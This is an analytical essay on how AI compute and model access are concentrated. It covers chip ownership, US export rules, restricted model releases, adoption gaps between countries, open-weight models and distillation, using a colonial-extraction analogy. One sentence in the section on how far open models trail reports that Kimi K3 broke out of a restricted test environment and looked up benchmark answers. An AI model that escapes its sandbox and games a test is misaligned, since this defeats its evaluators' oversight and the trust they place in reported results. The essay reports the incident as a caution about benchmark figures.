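Norway could tax its oil because the oil lay under its own seabed, but most governments have no similar control over AI hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. These shares are approximate because Epoch converts every chip into a number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, by comparing top speeds, and the useful work a chip does also depends on the task.

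### Owners, renters and rivals

The companies that own the chips often don't train the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but around half of that went to its cloud business. Meta owned about a tenth and used much of it to recommend posts and advertisements. Together, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

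Concentrated ownership of compute has not kept well-funded competitors out. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google supplies chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them. The colonial pattern would lead us to expect owners to keep compute for themselves, since supplying a rival with more chips helps it train a better model. But xAI may have had more chips than it could use profitably, and Google may think its rivals would find chips elsewhere.

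The largest AI developers may price everyone else out of computing power. The price of an hour on a rented AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two developers together started with 20 percent of the total and kept up OpenAI's pace, they would have about 84 percent after five years (20 × (4/3)^5). This is only an illustration, because spending on AI hardware is already close to $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising so fast. But a university or a small company could lose access because others outbid it, and a legislature could not restore that access by repealing a rule, since no rule would have caused the loss.

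### China's chips and Abu Dhabi's gigawatts

The United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent, according to 2025 Epoch estimates cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025). The same article cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that implies a smaller Chinese share. IDC expected China to reach 1,037 exaflops (quintillions of calculations a second) by the end of 2025. One H100 chip performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at the same precision, so this equals roughly a million H100s, or 6 to 7 percent of the world total for that date. Together, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in the database that Poleg uses in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

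Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what holds China back. It has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, its power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's power at about 946 megawatts. Horinger therefore has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but 7 percent of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much computing per megawatt.

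Huawei also can't make enough chips, because it doesn't have enough of the special fast memory they need. In 2026, Nvidia's usable supply of this memory is 73 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

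The United States restricts what China can buy, and China's share would be higher under the same Chinese institutions if American rules were looser, so it would be a mistake to attribute this gap to Chinese courts or property rights. China has also expanded quickly within these limits. Horinger had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and more than four times as many by August 2026. A strong state that can direct land, electricity and money to a few sites is good at building data centres, whether or not its citizens have political rights. *Why Nations Fail* allows for this kind of growth under extractive institutions but predicts that it won't last, and three or four years of building data centres is too short a period to test that prediction.

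The Gulf states are a harder case because the United States has chosen to supply them. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026, which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle in Indiana, had a capacity of about 1 gigawatt. If the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy with fairly reliable courts, completes the campus, it will have far more AI compute per person than most democracies. This fits a narrow version of the theory, in which secure contracts attract investment, but not the claim that investment requires political power to be widely shared.

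### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

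The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough computing power to run a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model.

The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to China. It restores older requirements for other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In the five added countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

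The exemption somewhat resembles Spain's colonial trade monopolies, which gave Spanish merchants privileges that local ones lacked. But Malaysians can still buy services from either kind of company, and the United States isn't taking anything they already had, so the rule is exclusionary rather than extractive. People in the five countries had no vote on the rule but can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

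BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, says the rule protects national security by stopping companies from getting round existing limits. That is credible, since a Chinese company can train a model as well on chips in Malaysia as on chips in Beijing. The preference for American companies may also have a security reason, because the US government can inspect and punish them more easily. If that is the reason, BIS should readily license Malaysian and Brazilian operators that accept the same inspections. If it keeps refusing them, the rule will look more like protection for American cloud companies.

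An earlier rule suggests that officials had more than security in mind. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and proof that American buyers have enough chips. The first two can help keep chips away from the Chinese military, but the last helps American companies get the hardware they want and would make little sense if the only aim were to keep it from China.

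### Public compute is small, except in China

A government can also widen access by buying compute itself. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. By late 2025, India was offering researchers and start-ups subsidised time on about 38,000 chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips that year. Public programmes of this size can support university research and smaller models in local languages, but their users can't train a model to rival OpenAI's.

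China plans on a larger scale. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project moves data processing to inland provinces and aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, measured at a higher numerical precision than IDC's figure. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in China in 2023. Many of these sites belong to companies, so the total overstates what the public can use. Whether publicly owned compute is inclusive depends on who decides which projects get time on the machines and whether applicants without political connections have a fair chance.

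### From free chatbots to vetted users

More than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools by late 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Most pay nothing, but free users seldom get the newest model or much time with it. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to consumers in November 2026 through its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. The version in Google Search has daily limits and is open only to adults in supported countries (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

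A year of this plan costs $1,200, which is more than most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo live on in a year. Developers can pay by use instead. At the standard rates from December 2026, a question and an answer of about 750 words each cost between 2 and 3 cents in total. Light use of a frontier model is therefore cheap almost everywhere. The price becomes a barrier again for the kind of use that could replace a team of professionals, because an AI agent that works for hours may read and write millions of tokens.

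Developers also limit some models to users they have approved. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to 12 founding partners and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing (Claude Fast, *Claude Mythos Preview*). Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It released the model's successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June (LLM Reference, *Claude Mythos Preview*), together with Fable 5, a version for general use. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and first gave it to selected cybersecurity specialists (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Thirteen days later, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

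The last column of the table shows the undiscounted cost of a large job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million.

| Model | Who could use it first | Time until a general release | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 52 organisations, then about 150 more | 63 days, as Fable 5 | $25 / $125 | $375 |
| Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners | None, since Fable 5 launched with it | $10 / $50 | $150 |
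| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | Still restricted | $8 / $40 | $120 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyberdefenders | 13 days | $2 / $10, doubling on 1 December | $30, then $60 |

Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to people who pass one of its verification programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The price of the company's restricted models fell by about two-thirds between April and the release of Mythos 5.2. A company that restricted a model mainly to charge its few users more would probably not have cut the price so far, though competition or cheaper computing could also have forced the cut.

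Some restrictions depend on nationality rather than intended use. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access from China to its service for developers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. Anthropic gave a security reason, that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help the military, and a commercial one, that the companies could use its models to build competing ones. The ban covers Chinese-owned toy makers as well as defence contractors, so it is much broader than misuse alone would justify, unless Anthropic has no reliable way to tell them apart. Licensing a few civilian firms under outside inspection would show whether Anthropic can make that distinction.

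### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because a model that can find and repair software flaws can also help criminals exploit them. According to the company, Mythos had already found thousands of flaws in critical infrastructure that the software's makers did not know about. Giving the model to defenders first let them fix some of these flaws before attackers had a similar model.

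The choice of users fits this explanation. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations rely on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's original announcement also listed other frontier developers among those with an essential role in the work, and a company would not normally give such a role to rivals it wanted to shut out. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic also gave the participants $100 million in credits.

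But Anthropic withheld the whole model, including abilities that threaten nobody, such as mathematics. On problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent, while Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 42.3 percent. Mathematicians and engineers would have benefited from this ability. The company's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so outsiders had no published rule to check the decision against.

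A shortage of compute could also explain the delay. Mythos Preview was expensive to use, and Anthropic was short of chips that spring while its revenue was growing very fast. But a company that only needed to ration compute could have sold access to whoever paid most. Anthropic instead chose users by how much damage an attack on them could do, which suggests that security was at least part of the reason.

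The later releases provide better evidence. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. When someone makes a high-risk request about cybersecurity or biology, Fable refuses or passes it to an older model, while Mythos answers vetted users. So Anthropic put the profitable abilities, such as writing software, on general sale and restricted mainly the dangerous ones. A company protecting a commercial lead would have done the reverse. The nine-week delay in the spring may mean that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards that could separate the dangerous abilities from the profitable ones, although it has a commercial interest in our believing this.

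Google's 13-day delay is harder to interpret. Delaying Carbon while competitors' models were on sale cost Google some income, so the delay probably wasn't meant to protect profits. The delay was also too short for defenders to repair much of the world's software. Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing of models, which may explain part of the delay. Counting the flaws defenders found and fixed during those 13 days would show whether the restricted period achieved anything.

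### Models that only the developer can use

Developers train and test every frontier model before selling it, so their own staff can use it before customers can. Measuring the delay from a model's announcement therefore understates the developer's head start. Anthropic's employees could have been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April, in addition to the 63 days of restricted release. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 84 days. When new versions arrive that often, a nine-week delay puts the developer a large part of a generation ahead.

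This lead matters most when the model is good at AI research, the capability developers have the strongest commercial reason to keep from competitors.

It is hard to tell what motivates a developer to hold back a model. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Olympiad proofs are harmless, so preventing misuse can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have been too slow, expensive or unreliable to sell. Outsiders saw only the delay, so they couldn't tell why OpenAI was waiting.

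If developers published the date their own staff began using each model for research, anyone could compare it with the date customers got access. Developers could also let independent researchers use internal models under strict security. A developer that feared only theft or misuse should be willing to admit researchers who could guard against both, including some who work on rival approaches. If it admitted only customers and investors, that would suggest it was protecting its lead.

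### Which countries use AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64, or about a billion people, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft bases it on adjusted data from its own software, so it may be less accurate in countries where few people use that software.

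凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the share of working-age people using AI in the second quarter of 2026 at 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) had put the shares at 27.5 and 15.4 percent in the previous quarter. The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, as news reports noted. But people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both quarters, so AI use grew at least as fast proportionally in the South.

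Richer countries use AI more. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that where income per person is 1 percent higher, use of Claude per person is about 0.7 percent higher. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that income still explained most of the difference in use between countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that income alone accounts for 84 percent of the variation in use of Claude across 114 countries, 87 percent for OpenAI's products across 88 countries, and 60 percent in Microsoft's figures for 106 countries.

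Part of the reason is practical. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) shows that access to electricity, internet use and digital skills also rise with national income. In Microsoft's figures, the share of workers in white-collar jobs explains slightly more of the variation than income does.

The best evidence that institutions matter comes from how deeply companies use AI. Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact* found that a score for institutional quality accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in the share of firms that have moved past basic uses. About a fifth of firms have done so in Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which have high scores, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland. Control of corruption and effective government were most strongly associated with deeper use. This roughly fits the theory, since institutions should matter more when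 a company makes a long-term investment in reorganising its work around a new technology than when an employee tries a chatbot.

However, the comparison covers only about 18 countries and does not adjust for income. Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom are richer per person than Greece and Poland, so the institutional score may simply reflect wealth. We also cannot compare Milken's 72 percent with the 84 percent for income and Claude, because the countries and the kind of use are different. A fair test would include income and institutional quality in the same calculation, using the same countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) shows how to do part of this for workplaces in Europe. It measures productivity in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so that AI cannot have changed the figure, and records computer use and training separately.

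Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, examined political institutions and income together, but measured attitudes to AI rather than its use. In surveys from 47 countries, people in less democratic countries accepted AI more readily. After controlling for income, education, age and knowledge of AI, a country five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of attitudes to AI. The difference is small, but it remained when they excluded China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. People who are used to unexplained decisions may object less when a machine makes them, and democracies may also give critics of AI more opportunity to be heard.

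The ranking of countries by AI use doesn't fit either explanation well. In the UAE 73.3 percent of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and in Singapore 64.3 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States, which is richer per person than the UAE and trains most of the best models, came 21st with 33 percent. France had reached almost 48 percent by March. Neither income nor the difference between democracy and monarchy can explain why Americans use AI less than the French. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reports that the Emirates' lead over Singapore is growing. Government promotion of AI in schools and public offices may matter more in these cases than wealth or political rights.

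People also use AI for different purposes in different countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that in two-thirds of countries, especially poorer ones, most early adopters used it mainly for schooling, while leisure use was more common in richer countries. A student in a poor country who has no tutor may gain more from a free chatbot than a Norwegian who uses it to plan a holiday. If so, counting users understates how much wide access benefits poorer countries. But the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* warns that poor electricity, skills, management and institutions make it harder for these countries to turn access into jobs and better public services.

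### Verdicts on the four predictions

**Developers will offer wide access when mass use is profitable and users can switch.** They do, but economies of scale could explain this just as well as users' bargaining power. Google's introductory price for Carbon was a fifth of Fable 5's, as we would expect if it wanted to win customers from competitors. But Google offered the discount to every developer, and if bargaining power were the reason, customers who might leave should have received the best terms. Competition probably lowered the price of frontier models and brought them to the public sooner.

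**Owners will restrict capabilities that lose value when others have them.** The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Developers have rented enormous amounts of compute to their rivals, which we would not expect if it were true, and the longest-lasting public restrictions cover hacking and biology, where there are strong safety reasons to restrict access. The prediction may well hold for internal models that speed up AI research, since developers have the most to gain by keeping those to themselves, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

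**Terms will get worse as developers depend less on outsiders.** Nobody has been able to test this prediction yet, because frontier developers still need customers. Anthropic more than tripled its annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and a company that relied mainly on its own use of AI would not need to sell so much. Chinese companies are the clearest losers so far, while US customers keep their access, which points to rivalry between states rather than declining dependence on customers. The doubling of Carbon's price isn't evidence of declining dependence either, since Google had announced it at launch. A better warning sign would be a developer with spare chips cutting off profitable domestic customers to use its models itself.

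The prediction that countries with broader institutions will obtain and use more AI fails in this form. Large sums of money, electricity and American permission explain access to compute better than political rights do, as China and the UAE show. National income is the best-supported explanation for how many people use AI, though no one has yet tested it properly against institutional quality. There is some support for a narrower claim, that firms make deeper use of AI where government is honest and contracts are secure, and it is worth testing with income controlled for.

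## What cheap copying changes

A tonne of silver from Potosí could pay the Spanish king's soldiers or stay in Peru, but not both. Economists call such a good rival, because one person's use of it leaves less for others. Land is rival, and so is labour, since a man drafted for the mine could not tend his own field that day. A colonial elite could therefore get rich by taking these things, and its gain was usually someone else's loss. The weights of an AI model are non-rival, because a million people can run copies of the same file without making the original less useful.

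A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, whether or not the good is rival. Frontier developers keep their weights on guarded servers and sell only the models' answers, so secret weights are non-rival but excludable. Once a developer publishes its weights or someone leaks them, they are in practice non-excludable too, because nobody can retrieve every copy, even with a court order.

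Some of the goods that colonial rulers sold could reproduce. After the Dutch wiped out the people of the Banda Islands, they treated nutmegs with lime before selling them so that buyers could not grow their own trees. In 1770 the French official Pierre Poivre got seedlings to Mauritius anyway, and the British later planted nutmeg across their own empire. The Dutch lost their monopoly mainly to other colonial powers, which had the land and labour to grow the trees. Copying an AI model may likewise help mainly those who have the chips to run it.

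### Two hours to download, 13 chips to run

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is about 1,000 gigabytes. A one-gigabit internet connection carries an eighth of a gigabyte per second, so the download takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours, and a second copy costs no more to send than the first.

To run at a useful speed, the model needs all those bytes in fast memory at once. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5), plus some memory for users' conversations. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour in completed deals and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Renting 13 chips therefore costs between $36 and $46 an hour. The lower price comes to about $312,000 a year, which a university hospital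 could afford but almost no individual could.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a real model of this kind, though larger. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, though the smaller format usually reduces accuracy somewhat (问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Even the smaller version fills the memory of 18 H100s, and 问舟 points out that being able to download a model does not mean being able to run it.

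Serving many people takes far more chips. Suppose a million users each ask ten questions a day, and each question has 1,000 tokens and each answer 500. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, and each of those takes roughly two calculations. The following estimate assumes that the chips achieve a tenth of their top speed:

- tokens a day: 1 million × 15,000 = 15 billion
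- calculations a day: 15 billion × 2 × 104 billion = 3.1 × 10²¹
- what one H100 can do in a day: 8.6 × 10¹⁸
- chips needed: about 360, or 720 with enough spare capacity for busy hours

At $2.74 an hour each, 720 chips cost about $47,000 a day, or just under 5 cents per user. Moonshot's list price is $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the same use would cost $70,000 a day at that price. The estimate is rough but seems about right.

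A hundred million light users would need about 72,000 H100s, which is most of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. An AI agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million in a day would cost $30 at Moonshot's prices, over 400 times as much as a light user.

Chips get cheaper when supply catches up with demand. Rental prices rose early in 2026, but by late November sellers had too many servers and rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. SpaceX cut its rental price for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent (Parekh 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). A glut lets more people afford chips, but chips are still a rival good, because each one serves only one customer at a time.

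### Downloading, distilling and rediscovering

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its abilities. Anyone with the hardware can run Kimi independently of Moonshot, adapt it to a local language or sell access to it, as long as they follow the licence Moonshot wrote for the model.

Distillation doesn't require the weights. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. If the answers include worked steps, the student learns a method that the teacher may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did this openly with its own models in January 2025. It trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large model, R1. One student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a hard American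 mathematics contest, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained by trial and error solved 47 percent. The student was far cheaper to run than R1, although DeepSeek had needed R1 to make it.

Rivals can also find a method for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its weights and an account of the method. Knowing that an approach works saves rivals from spending money on approaches that don't. But OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so even in this best-known case of rediscovery it is hard to tell how much was copied.

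### How far Kimi trails

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measures the delay in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model to score as well on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows some of his results.

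| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The delay grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its predecessor, K3, started 95 days behind and was more than six months behind when Moonshot published the new weights. Someone who relied only on Moonshot's open models would have spent most of that time three to six months behind the best public model.

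Epoch AI's own index shows a similar gap. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (Epoch AI). An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to show that open models are falling behind. Over a longer period, the gap has clearly narrowed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, averaged scores on four tests from each period, with the best result on each test set to 100. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

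Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The most likely reason is that some developers, deliberately or not, train their models to do well on public tests. Another reason for caution is that Kimi K3 broke out of a restricted test environment in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

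Kimi K3.1 Pro is also much closer to the frontier on some tasks than on others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a closed model, and on a set of very hard academic questions it scored 39.4 against 65.8 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026)). On Agent Arena, which ranked Kimi using more than 17,500 real sessions, it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall. A company may lose nothing by choosing Kimi for routine coding but could lose a lot if it wants an agent to write an entire program.

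Leading closed models can also widen their lead quickly. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, second only to Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, which may explain some of the wider gap, but competitors had also released several stronger models in those six weeks.

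Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, outsiders are further behind than these figures show.

### What last summer's best model costs now

Copying and competition have quickly lowered the price of any given level of AI ability. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024, about 280 times less.

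Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the Progress Index, went on sale in October at $2 and $10. The price of that level of ability fell by four-fifths in 136 days. This probably overstates the saving on some jobs, since a cheaper model may use more tokens to finish the same task. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the Progress Index doesn't measure how well they do in particular uses.

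*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rental prices rose, so cheaper chips don't explain the fall. What customers pay also depends on how efficiently a model uses its chips and how much profit the seller takes. Open-weight models tend to lower that profit because any cloud company can offer the same model.

The best model at any moment doesn't get cheaper in this way. Du's pricing study found no clear downward trend in flagship prices. Open models make existing tasks much cheaper, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up" (Interconnects). Getting last summer's capabilities at a fifth of the price is a large gain for a teacher marking essays, but little use to a drug company whose competitor has this winter's model.

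### What doesn't come with the file

A person who downloads Kimi gets a finished model but not the means to make the next one. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more of the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, across hundreds of fields. The company writes that this meant rebuilding its training software, test environments and scheduling. Outsiders can modify the published weights, but they would need many chips and much of this unpublished engineering to improve the model as much as Moonshot did.

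They would also need money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that revenue brings in further investment, so the long-term race between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. This is especially hard for a company that gives its weights away, because cloud companies can sell its model without having paid to train it. Moonshot may decide that the publicity is worth the lost revenue, or it may stop publishing its weights. If it stopped, users would keep its present models, but those would fall further behind every month.

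Interconnects suggests that closed developers could gain a clear technical lead by training models continuously on live feedback from users. A developer whose model serves millions of people sees which answers they correct and which tasks they abandon. Open-weight models are attractive because people can run them on their own machines, but the developers get no such feedback from those users.

Other advantages vanish once everybody has the same ability. The first trading firm to notice a mispriced share makes the profit, and the first laboratory to find a molecule gets the patent. A laboratory that gets its copy of the model 93 days later can still find the molecule but can no longer patent it. The opportunities a model creates are therefore often rival, even though the model itself is non-rival.

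The gap in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the delay between them stays the same. If the best closed model improves by 2 points a month, a four-month delay means a gap of 8 points. If AI then helps its developer work twice as fast and open developers stay four months behind, the gap becomes 16 points. Open developers might also use AI to speed up, but probably without access to the strongest models for AI research.

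### Making a file scarce again

The owner of a non-rival good has to rely on secrecy and law, which both have gaps, whereas a mine owner could use a fence and guards.

Secrecy is the stronger protection for weights, and trade secret law supports it. American law protects valuable information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it punishes theft and breaches of confidence. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. But the law allows competitors to discover the same information independently or to learn it by studying a product they obtained honestly.

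This law does not clearly cover distillation, because a distiller learns from answers that the developer sold. Copyright offers little protection either, since the US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote without human authorship. Developers therefore rely on terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. But these terms bind only the people who agreed to them, not someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website. The developers' objection to others training on their models' outputs is also hard to defend on principle, because several of them trained on books and articles without the owners' permission.

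Because contracts offer weak protection, developers also try to make distillation harder. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and showed them a summary, partly to keep competitors from learning from it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect large-scale distillation, tightened its account checks and shared technical evidence with other developers. Detection is difficult because a distiller's questions can look like those of any busy customer.

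The American government has also put pressure on the same companies. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. By the end of November, Parekh described China's AI companies as under growing pressure from the combined curbs on smuggled chips, distillation and chips rented in South-East Asia.

Blocking fraudulent accounts takes nothing from anyone, so by the definition used here it is exclusion at most. A law banning the models copied through those accounts could be extractive. Kimi costs half as much as Opus 5.5, so with the ban, a customer for whom the two work equally well would pay $60 instead of $30 for the large job above. American customers could vote against such a law, but customers in other countries could not if their governments adopted the ban under American pressure.

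Such measures have a fair security justification, because a distilled model may acquire a dangerous ability without the teacher's safeguards. If that is the main concern, developers and officials should concentrate on questions about hacking and biology. If they work just as hard to stop the copying of office skills and ordinary programming, they are probably protecting revenue or a national lead.

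### An exit for outsiders, or one firm serving the world

Non-rivalry also favours large companies. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and serves 100 million people. It has to recover $10 from each person, while a competitor that spends the same and serves 1 million people has to recover $1,000. Running the model costs both companies about $17 per person a year, by the estimate for Kimi above, so the larger company can break even in the first year by charging $27, far less than the $1,017 its competitor would need. Colonial mines didn't have this advantage, because digging twice as much silver took roughly twice as much work.

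Carvalho argues that AI could concentrate the world economy more than earlier technologies did. A factory's reach depends on where it is, whereas a company in California can sell the same model everywhere, and other firms need that model for their own work. In the worst case he considers, the leading companies could cut off a country's access to their models, with an effect like that of a national strike. He adds that this depends on how easily and cheaply competitors can catch up.

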